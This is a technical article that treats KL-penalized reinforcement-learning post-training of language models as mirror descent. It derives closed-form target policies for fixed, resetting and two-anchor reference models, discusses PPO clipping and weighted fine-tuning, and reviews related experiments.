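# Anchoring a fine-tuned language model to its base model, viewed as mirror descent

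## Background: policies, the reference-model penalty and mirror descent

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and post-training then shifts it toward responses that people or automatic checkers score highly, often by reinforcement learning. A model optimized too strongly for a score may lose fluency or abilities it had before post-training. Most training runs therefore penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one the run started from. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

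Optimization theorists had used the same construction for decades in mirror descent, a method from the late 1970s. Each step improves an objective while penalizing distance from the current point. If the objective is expected reward and the distance is KL divergence, one step of mirror descent is the same as one penalized reinforcement learning problem. Given the starting model's probabilities and the rewards, one can then calculate the trained model's ideal probabilities, and so which of the starting model's behaviors should become more likely, become less likely or stay the same. Gradient training of a neural network only approximates this result.

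### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model reads a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over responses a policy. The network's weights, $\theta$, determine the policy, but most of the theory concerns the distribution itself. The base model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is the policy at the start of the reinforcement learning run, whether or not it has already been instruction-tuned.

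Training repeats a short cycle. The model samples responses to a batch of prompts, and a scoring rule gives each response a number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The rule may be a program that compares a final answer with the known one, or a second network trained to predict human preferences. The aim is to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, treat post-training as a bandit problem with one prompt, one complete response and one reward. This suits a model that answers a maths question in a single response better than an agent that takes many turns with outside tools.

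Nobody can differentiate a checker's verdict with respect to the weights. REINFORCE, which Huang and colleagues credit to Williams (1992), gets round this by differentiating the probabilities instead:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,].$$

(We omit the prompt for brevity.) The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, so we can estimate it from a batch of sampled responses. Quantities of the form $\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi]$ are called policy gradients. The update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J$, with learning rate $\alpha$, raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since the probabilities sum to one. Most implementations subtract roughly the average reward, and the difference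 is called the advantage of a response. PPO and GRPO, the best-known algorithms in post-training, add refinements such as clipping and batch reuse to this update.

The gradient depends heavily on how likely the model already is to produce each response. If rewards are only 0 or 1, a batch with no correct responses gives a gradient estimate of exactly zero. Even the exact gradient has this dependence. For a single prompt and a policy with one free logit per response, the derivative of $J$ with respect to the logit of response $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)$. If $y$ has probability 0.001, this derivative is a thousandth of the advantage $r(y) - J$.

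### KL divergence in both directions

For two policies on the same prompt, the KL divergence averages the logarithm of their probability ratio. The average has to run over the responses of one policy or the other, and the choice matters. Reverse KL averages over the trained policy's responses, and forward KL over the reference model's:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

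Both are zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a reference model has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One trained policy almost never produces the second response. Another produces the third in half of all samples.

| Trained policy | Probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly drops a common response | 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.62 nats | 1.57 nats |
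| Promotes a rare response | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.27 nats | 0.60 nats |

Reverse KL is twice as large for the promotion as for the loss, while forward KL is larger for the loss. If a policy drops the second response entirely and moves its probability to the first, its reverse KL is only 0.68 nats, but its forward KL is infinite. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise describes the reverse penalty as large where the new model puts substantial probability on text the reference finds unlikely, and the forward penalty as large where the new model neglects text the reference finds likely. A reverse KL penalty is therefore good at preventing strange new output but rather weak at preventing the model from losing responses it used to give.

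### The penalized objective and where it came from

The usual objective of a post-training run is expected reward minus a multiple of the reverse KL to the reference model:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with the KL averaged over prompts. The penalty strength $\beta$ converts nats into units of reward. At $\beta = 0$ only reward counts, and as $\beta$ grows the best policy approaches the reference model. The number means nothing without the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

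The idea came to sequence models from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to recurrent networks that write melodies or chemical formulas as strings of characters. They trained a network on data and kept a fixed copy as the prior. A second network, starting from the same weights, learned to maximize $\mathbb{E}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, where $q$ is the new policy, $p$ is the prior, and the constant $c$ plays the role of $\beta$. They distrusted their own rewards because the rules of music theory capture only part of what makes a melody good, and a network trained on those rules alone can overwrite what it learned from real music. They also mention an earlier algorithm, Ψ-learning, whose prior was the policy from the previous iteration,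 so the choice between a fixed and a moving reference predates its use on large language models.

Three years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to preference fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Human labelers chose the best of four sampled texts, a reward model was trained to predict their choices, and PPO trained the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus the penalty. They used the penalty mainly because the reward model was trained only on text from the original model and, in some runs, from the model in training. Its scores mean little for text unlike its training data, so a policy that moves far from the original model can get high scores for bad writing. The penalty also kept the output varied, as an entropy bonus would. In the tasks on writing style,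 the penalty was part of the task itself, because the labelers judged style and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term for coherence and relevance. They wrote that optimizing a sentiment score without any constraint would lead to incoherent text.

They scaled the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's output, and used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they instead set a target KL, which was 10 nats for positive sentiment, and a controller raised $\beta$ when the measured KL exceeded the target and lowered it when the KL fell short. At 10 nats, the log-probability of a text sampled from the trained policy is on average 10 higher under that policy than under the reference, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Over 24 tokens, the difference averages about 0.4 nats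 per token.

According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still regularize with a KL penalty on the model's own samples as of 2026. The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run.

### From gradient ascent to mirror descent

Ordinary gradient ascent on a function $f$ moves from $x_t$ to $x_t + \eta \nabla f(x_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. *Unifying mirror descent and dual averaging* (2019) presents the same step (in the form for minimizing) as the solution of a small optimization problem. Replace $f$ by its linear approximation at $x_t$, subtract a charge for distance, and maximize:

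$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \Big\{ \langle \nabla f(x_t), x \rangle - \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|x - x_t\|^2 \Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\nabla f(x_t) = (x - x_t)/\eta$, which rearranges to the gradient ascent update $x = x_t + \eta \nabla f(x_t)$. Without the penalty, the problem would have no solution, because a nonzero linear function has no maximum in unbounded space.

Squared distance is a poor fit for probabilities. Going from 0.49 to 0.47 and going from 0.02 to 0 are moves of the same length, yet the second one removes a response for good. Mirror descent lets the user choose another measure. Take any convex, differentiable function $\Phi$. Its Bregman divergence is

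$$D_\Phi(x, y) = \Phi(x) - \Phi(y) - \langle \nabla\Phi(y),\, x - y \rangle,$$

the gap at $x$ between $\Phi$ and the tangent to $\Phi$ drawn at $y$. Convexity keeps the gap from being negative. With $\Phi(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$ the gap is half the squared distance and nothing has changed. For probability distributions the standard choice is negative entropy, $\Phi(x) = \sum_i x_i \log x_i$, whose gradient has components $\log y_i + 1$. Substituting,

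$$D_\Phi(x,y) = \sum_i x_i \log\frac{x_i}{y_i} - \sum_i x_i + \sum_i y_i = \mathrm{KL}(x \,\|\, y),$$

because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The new point stands first in the divergence, so with the current policy as reference this is the reverse KL, the direction that post-training uses.

The mirror descent step maximizes $\eta\langle g, x\rangle - \mathrm{KL}(x \,\|\, x_t)$ over all probability distributions, with $g = \nabla f(x_t)$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one turns the condition for a maximum into $\eta g_i - \log(x_i/x_{t,i}) - 1 - \lambda = 0$. Hence

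$$x_{t+1,i} = \frac{x_{t,i}\, e^{\eta g_i}}{\sum_j x_{t,j}\, e^{\eta g_j}}.$$

The step multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on its own slope, then rescales all of them to sum to one. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) calls this method on probability distributions by its older name, exponentiated gradient descent. Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014) describes the same step using the gradient of the "mirror map" $\Phi$, which maps the probabilities to their logarithms (plus one). The method takes an ordinary gradient step on those values, then applies the inverse map and renormalizes to get probabilities again.

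The three-response model from above shows the difference. Suppose the first response has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0, and let $f$ be expected reward, so that the slopes are the rewards. A squared-distance step with $\eta = 0.1$, projected back onto the probability distributions, gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The rare third response drops to zero even though it has the same reward as the second. A mirror descent step that also brings the first response to 0.55 needs $\eta \approx 0.24$ and gives 0.55, 0.43 and 0.018. The second and third responses keep their ratio of 24.5 to 1, and no finite step can take either of them to zero.

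The choice of divergence also changes how fast the method provably converges. For concave objectives whose slopes stay within a fixed range, the error bounds in *Convex Optimization* shrink like $\sqrt{n/t}$ for squared distance and like $\sqrt{(\log n)/t}$ for KL, where $n$ is the number of possible outcomes and $t$ the number of steps. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{113}$ different texts of 24 tokens, which makes the first bound useless, but the logarithm of that number is about 260. The KL bound assumes a start from the uniform distribution, where every text is equally likely. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that starts from an arbitrary policy and replaces $\log n$ with the KL divergence from the best policy to the initial one. This term is smaller when the base model gives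 the best response a higher probability, and at a probability of one in a thousand it is about 7.

Nemirovski and Yudin introduced mirror descent, and their 1983 book is the usual citation. *Tutorial on Mirror Descent* (Nemirovski, 2012) dates the general scheme to 1979 and credits the modern form, a linear approximation plus a divergence, to *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization* (Beck and Teboulle, 2003). The original method minimizes, but researchers keep the word "descent" even when they maximize a reward.

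### The proximal point method

The proximal point method is closely related to mirror descent, but it uses the function itself instead of a linear approximation. In the version Rockafellar (1976) studied in *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm*, the next point minimizes the function plus a squared-distance term, $f(z) + \tfrac{1}{2c_k}\|z - z_k\|^2$, where $c_k$ is the step size. A Bregman divergence can replace the squared distance, as in mirror descent, and *Global minimisation of nonconvex functions by generalising the mirror descent method* (2024) states the algorithm in that form. Each step can be harder to compute than a mirror descent step, since the full function may be hard to optimize even with the added term. In the terminology of *Group Entropies and Mirror Duality* (2026), the proximal update is implicit and the mirror descent update is the explicit approximation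 to it. The proximal condition involves the gradient at the new point, which is not yet known, so mirror descent uses the gradient at the old point instead.

If $f$ is linear, its gradient is the same at both points and the two methods coincide. Expected reward is linear in the policy. For one prompt it is $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$, and its slope with respect to the probability of response $y$ is $r(y)$ whatever the policy. With $\pi_t$ as the reference model, the policy that fully maximizes $J_\beta$ is therefore both a proximal point step and a mirror descent step from $\pi_t$. The step size is $\eta = 1/\beta$, so a stronger penalty means a shorter step. This policy, the exact step, is the reference model reweighted by $e^{\eta r}$. Hsu and colleagues show the same equivalence for PPO with a reverse KL penalty to the previous policy, using advantages in place of rewards. If the reference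 stays fixed at the base model, the training target is a single step from that model, however many gradient updates the run makes. Mirror descent proper moves the reference to the new policy after every step.

The match between the mirror descent and proximal point steps depends on the reward staying fixed. If developers retrain the reward model during the run, each version defines a new objective. An entropy bonus, or a second KL penalty to some other model, adds curvature to the objective, so the two steps differ, though only slightly when they are short.

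Expected reward is also linear only in the distribution over whole responses. It is not linear in the probabilities of single tokens, because these multiply along a response, and Huang and colleagues point out that it is not even concave in the weights of a softmax policy, such as a language model. No formula gives the weights that produce the exact step, so an optimizer makes a limited number of noisy gradient updates, and the network may be unable to represent the target policy at all. Hsu and colleagues account for the inexact updates by adding an error term to their bound, equal to the inaccuracy of each step divided by $\eta$. When the network cannot represent the target, they aim for the closest policy it can represent, measured in reverse KL.

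## Identifying which update a training run makes

Two training runs with the same reward and the same $\beta$ can have different target policies, because the target also depends on which model supplies the reference probabilities and whether that model changes during the run. Both can usually be found in the training code, which loads a checkpoint as the reference and may later overwrite it with newer weights. The code may also contain a second term that ties the policy to a recent version of itself, such as another KL penalty or PPO's ratio clipping. The algorithm's name is not enough to identify the update, since GRPO can run with a fixed reference, with reference resets or with no KL penalty at all.

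### A fixed reference

For a single prompt, the exact step from the reference model is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into the penalized objective, the reference model cancels:

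$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity. By this identity, the objective value of any other policy is lower than that of the exact step $\pi^*$ by $\beta$ times the policy's reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

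Suppose the base model solves a problem in 20% of samples, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The exact step multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the odds go from 0.25 to 1.85 and the success rate from 20% to about 65%. The penalized objective is 0.41 at this policy and 0.20 at the base model. A policy that always succeeds gets a reward of 1, but its KL of 1.61 nats adds a penalty of 0.805, so its objective is 0.195, slightly below the base model's. More gradient updates bring the policy closer to 65%, but moving it well past that point would lower the objective.

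PPO and GRPO sample new responses from the current or a recent policy throughout the run, but this does not change the reference. As Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, those samples only estimate the objective. The penalty still measures distance from the fixed reference, so the target stays the same.

### A reference that resets

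With reference resets, each segment of the run starts a new problem whose reference is the policy that the previous segment produced. If every segment completes its exact step, then

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{\eta r}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{\eta r} \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{2\eta r}, \qquad \ldots, \qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{T\eta r}.$$

The normalizing constants do not depend on the response, so they do not affect the ratio between two responses. Since $\eta = 1/\beta$, the exponent after $i$ steps from the base model is $i r/\beta = r/(\beta/i)$. A single exact step from the base model with penalty strength $\beta/i$ has the same exponent, so it produces the same policy. Shu and colleagues prove this result, as do Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human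 Feedback*.

In the example, a second step with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, raising them to 13.6, a success rate of about 93%. One step from the base model with $\beta = 0.25$ multiplies the odds by $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and gives the same success rate. The step sizes $1/\beta_t$ also add up when $\beta$ varies between segments. If developers change the reward as well, the exponent is the sum of $r_t/\beta_t$.

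A published value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the number of resets. For a summarization task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.08 for runs without resets, and between 0.2 and 0.4 for runs with them. They also compared a run at $\beta = 0.06$ without resets to one at $\beta = 0.3$ with a reset every 200 updates. Five exact steps at 0.3 have the same target as one exact step at 0.06. After 1,200 updates, the two runs scored roughly the same on the reward model they were trained on, but a separate, stronger reward model scored the run with resets clearly higher.

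The equivalence applies to the final policy, not to the data sampled during training. Suppose the base model solves a problem only 1% of the time and the budget is 16 samples. If all 16 come from the base model, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 15%. If 8 come from the base model and 8 from the policy after one exact step at $\beta = 0.5$, which succeeds 7% of the time, the chance is about 48%. Shu and colleagues prove more generally that, for the same number of samples, refreshing the sampler after each exact step always gives a better chance of seeing a high-reward response, provided that the base model sometimes produces one. But the calculation assumes the first step is exact, and 8 samples at a 1% success rate would usually contain no correct answer to learn from.

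### Two anchors at once

A run can also penalize distance from the base model and from the last policy together. Let $\beta$ be the total penalty strength and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, the share that goes to the base model. The next policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big).$$

Both divergences average over the same policy $\pi$, so we can merge them. The bracket equals

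$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log\pi - \alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}} - (1-\alpha)\log\pi_t\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}}\Big],$$

which is, up to a constant, the reverse KL to a single reference model, the normalized geometric mixture $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. The formula for a fixed reference then applies with this mixture in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

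$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}\;\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\;e^{r/\beta}.$$

The sequence settles where $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t = \pi$. Dividing both sides by $\pi^{1-\alpha}$ then leaves $\pi^\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{base}}^\alpha\, e^{r/\beta}$, and taking the $\alpha$-th root gives $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$. This is the fixed-reference optimum for penalty strength $\alpha\beta$. The last-policy anchor affects it only through the smaller coefficient on the base model.

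If training starts from the base model, every iterate has the form $\pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{c_t r}$, with $c_0 = 0$ and $c_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,c_t + 1/\beta$. The solution is $c_t = \frac{1}{\alpha\beta}\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big)$, so the gap between $c_t$ and its limit, $\frac{1}{\alpha\beta}$, is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ at each step. At $\alpha = 1$, $c_t$ reaches its limit in the first step and stays there, as with a fixed reference. As $\alpha$ goes to 0, $c_t$ goes to $t/\beta$, the exponent when the reference is reset at every step.

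| Exact steps at β = 0.5 | Fixed reference | Reset after every step | Two anchors, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 65% | 93% | 83% |
| 3 | 65% | 99% | 89% |
| Limit | 65% | 100% | 93% |

The two-anchor limit of 93% is again the policy that one step at $\beta = 0.25$ would give.

This update is also a mirror descent step on the penalized objective $J_{\alpha\beta}$, with step size $1/\beta$. The gradient of $J_{\alpha\beta}$ at the last policy $\pi_t$ is $r - \alpha\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{base}})$ plus a constant. Dividing this gradient by $\beta$, exponentiating, and multiplying by $\pi_t$ gives the same geometric mixture, once normalized. The update is also a proximal point step on the same objective, but with the longer step size $1/((1-\alpha)\beta)$, because the penalty to the base model adds curvature.

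*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses the two-anchor update for multi-turn conversations. In its main setting, a preference model that compares two whole conversations replaces the fixed reward, so the value of a response depends on the policy it competes against. The method keeps the penalty for diverging from the base model constant and strengthens the penalty for diverging from the last policy during training. The paper proves that, with exact updates, the KL from the target to the current policy falls in proportion to $1/t$. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats once the penalty for diverging from the base model is included. With a fixed reward model instead, the same method converges to the fixed-reference optimum.

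For single responses with a fixed reward, exact training would not need the second anchor, since one step with the right penalty reaches the optimum. The anchor can help when the reward depends on the policy, or when each step is inexact and a large one might do damage. Lang and colleagues include the second anchor in their algorithm but dropped it to save computation in their experiments on T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, so the runs they report are anchored only to the fixed base model. They argue that the penalty to the base model already keeps training stable, though they expect the second penalty would help.

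### PPO's ratio clipping

Most PPO runs on language models use two looser anchors, a KL penalty to the base model and a clip relative to the policy that generated the current batch. For each sampled token, PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once this ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$ for a token with positive advantage, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ for one with negative advantage, that token contributes no further gradient. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

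Clipping and a KL penalty to the last policy have similar aims, but Hsu and colleagues show that they behave differently. Clipping removes the incentive to move further once the ratio leaves the allowed range, but it neither limits how far a single gradient update can overshoot nor pulls the policy back. A KL penalty produces a gradient in the opposite direction after an overshoot, so the remaining updates on the batch can correct it.

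They tested the difference on a toy problem with 100 actions, of which about half had reward 0, about half had reward near 0.5, and one had an average reward of 1. PPO with clipping settled on a mediocre action in about half of the runs. When a batch doesn't contain the best action, clipped PPO tends to raise the probability of the mediocre ones by the full permitted ratio, and after a few such batches it hardly ever samples the best one. With a learning rate 100 times lower, clipped PPO still failed in 15% of runs, while PPO with a reverse KL penalty to the last policy succeeded in all 20. With 1,000 actions, the penalized version succeeded in only about 30% of runs and the clipped version in fewer than 10%. The convergence guarantee for KL-penalized PPO thus does not carry over to clipping, although a problem with one state and a hundred actions is much simpler than training a language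 model.

The clip cannot shift the final policy, because once the policy stops changing, every ratio is 1 and the clip is inactive. In a run with clipping and a KL penalty to the base model, the target is still $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and the clip only affects how the run gets there. A run with clipping and no KL penalty has no term that refers to the base model. It resembles a long series of steps with resets, and its exponent keeps growing for as long as training continues. The size of the steps depends on the clip range, the learning rate and the number of updates per batch.

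### From distributions to weights

The closed forms describe moves in the space of distributions, but an optimizer moves the weights. The natural gradient connects the two. For a small change in the weights, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_t}) \approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_t)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_t), \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta_t}}\big[\nabla\log\pi\;\nabla\log\pi^\top\big],$$

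where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly each direction in weight space changes the policy. Maximizing the linearized reward minus $\beta$ times this quadratic gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\nabla J(\theta_t),$$

the natural gradient update. One round of KL-penalized PPO is approximately one such update, as Hsu and colleagues note. Forward and reverse KL have the same quadratic approximation, so the direction of the penalty hardly matters when steps are short. In their benchmark runs the two divergences had a correlation close to 1 throughout training.

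Ordinary gradient ascent leaves out $F^{-1}$. In the two-outcome example, if a single weight $z$ is the log-odds of success $p$, the gradient of expected reward and $F$ are both $p(1-p)$. They cancel, so the natural gradient adds exactly $1/\beta$ to the log-odds whatever the value of $p$, which is the mirror descent step. Ordinary gradient ascent instead adds the learning rate times $p(1-p)$. This is 0.16 times the learning rate at a success rate of 20% and 0.0099 times at 1%, so the log-odds of the harder problem move about 16 times more slowly.

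In a large network, $F$ has a row and a column for every weight, and developers use optimizers such as Adam that do not invert it. Changing the weights for one prompt also changes the policy on others. The closed forms therefore give the target of a run but describe its path only roughly. Shu and colleagues account for inexact training as drift, the difference between the policy a segment reaches and the policy the exact step would have produced. Their bound on lost reward sums the drift over all segments.

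If the code resets the reference model before every gradient update, $\beta$ has no effect, and the learning rate alone sets the size of the step. This is because the KL divergence has its minimum where the policy equals the reference model, so its gradient there is zero. PPO's clip is likewise inactive on the first update of each batch. Ackermann and colleagues make only one update per batch, so their version of GRPO reduces to REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline, apart from the KL penalty.

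### When the samples come from another policy

Some methods replace the policy gradient with weighted fine-tuning. They sample responses, weight each one by a function of its reward, and train the model to imitate them in proportion to those weights. Shu and colleagues show that the target of this training is the normalized product of the sampling policy and the weight. If the samples come from the base model and the weights are $e^{r/\beta}$, this product is the fixed-reference target. If the samples come from the current policy, the same weights give a step from the current policy, and repeating that step produces the same sequence as resets, whichever model the developers call the reference. Keeping the base model as the reference requires multiplying the weight by $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)/q(y)$, where $q$ is the sampling policy.

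The form of the weight also changes the target. With a reward of 0 or 1, weighting by the reward itself discards all failures, so the target in the 20% example is 100% success instead of 65%. Shu and colleagues compared exponential weights with raw rewards on samples from the same base model, Qwen3-8B. Exponential weights scored 90.7% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, against 89.2% for raw rewards, and 62.0% against 58.4% on the harder MATH set. These are single runs, so the 1.5-point gap on GSM8K could be noise.

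Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, finds a similar bias when a run computes probability ratios against the reference model but takes its data from elsewhere, such as a mixture of older models or human writers. Each policy's probabilities must sum to one, and with such data the multiplier for this constraint enters the exponent with a different weight for each response. When advantages are centered on the reference model's average, the resulting policy generally favors responses that are more common in the data than under the reference. Liu removes the bias by learning one additional scalar per prompt, which absorbs the normalization.

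### Experiments with two anchors

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models benefit from the second KL penalty by fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a dataset of helpful dialogue. Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored responses during training and judged the results on 1,000 test prompts.

| Method | Win rate over starting model | Win rate over PPO | Base share α | Total β | Pull to base αβ |
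|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with clipping | 80.9% | – | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Two KL penalties, no clipping | 88.4% | 58.5% | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Two KL penalties and clipping | 90.4% | 60.4% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

He and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that ordinary PPO confines the policy to the overlap between a region around the base model and a region around the last policy, and that this overlap shrinks as the two models move apart. This explanation fails for exact steps, because the region around the last policy moves with the policy and only the base penalty determines where training ends. The two-penalty runs had a base penalty three to five times weaker, which by itself allows a higher reward. But the search for PPO's best setting included $\beta = 0.01$, close to the 0.009 of the clipped variant, so the weaker penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The two-penalty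 runs also used three times the learning rate of the other reinforcement learning methods and made one pass over each batch, while PPO made four. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

The paper's main method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), is weighted fine-tuning on samples from the last policy. The weight is $(\pi_{\text{base}}/\pi_t)^\alpha\, e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage. Raising the correction for the sampling policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}/\pi_t$, to the power $\alpha$ makes the geometric mixture of the two policies the reference. DAR was tested on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, with three random seeds each and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Its best checkpoints beat the starting model in 92.4% of comparisons on average, against 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of the lead over GRPO comes from summarization, where DAR won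 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. On harmlessness, DAR won 85.8% and GRPO 85.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR averaged 82.6% and the best competing method 76.7%.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the second anchor. In these runs $\alpha$ was 0.1 and $\beta$ was 0.05, with advantages divided by their standard deviation in the batch. An exact step would multiply the odds of a response one standard deviation above average, relative to an average one, by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. But He and colleagues cap the weight at 20 and make four gradient updates per batch. When the base model and the last policy give a response similar probabilities, the cap applies if the response is more than about 0.15 standard deviations above average. At these settings, DAR therefore comes close to imitating all clearly above-average responses equally and ignoring the rest, which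 is quite different from the closed-form update. When He and colleagues optimized the same two-anchor objective with a policy gradient and no cap, the reward collapsed during training, so the regression loss and its cap account for part of DAR's success.

They also report that DAR gets more reward for a given KL than other methods. But for DAR, they measured KL as the $\alpha$-weighted combination of the two divergences. At $\alpha = 0.1$, nine tenths of the weight is on the distance from the last policy, which is usually small, so the comparison does not show that DAR stayed closer to the base model.

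The results of varying $\alpha$ at fixed $\beta$ agreed with the fixed-point formula. Smaller values of $\alpha$ weaken the pull to the base model, and in the helpfulness runs they raised performance and lengthened responses. At $\alpha = 0$, where the exponent has no finite limit, the model produced needlessly long answers, and 8% of its responses never reached an end-of-text token.

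## Predicting which base-model dispositions survive

All the exact steps described so far produce policies of one form:

$$\pi_s(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{s\,r(y)}.$$

The total exponent $s$ is $1/\beta$ with a fixed reference, $T/\beta$ after $T$ steps with resets, and at most $1/(\alpha\beta)$ with two anchors. A disposition is a measurable tendency, such as a style, a solution method or a readiness to refuse. For one prompt and an unchanging reward, the formula determines what happens to every disposition, and the rules below follow from it.

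### Responses with equal reward

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes the normalizing constant:

$$\log\frac{\pi_s(y_1)}{\pi_s(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)} + s\,\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big).$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero for any $s$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that when a checker only marks answers right or wrong, the right answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. If the base model's correct solutions use algebra 15 times as often as geometry, so do those of a model trained to the exact optimum. Lowering $\beta$ or resetting the reference model does not change this ratio.

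The rule also holds for a forward KL penalty, although the optimum is then $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It still holds when GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the exact solution of each GRPO iteration, in which all correct answers share one exponent and all incorrect answers share another. Both exponents depend on the previous success rate, so the effective step size varies with the difficulty of the prompt, but the ratios within each group do not change.

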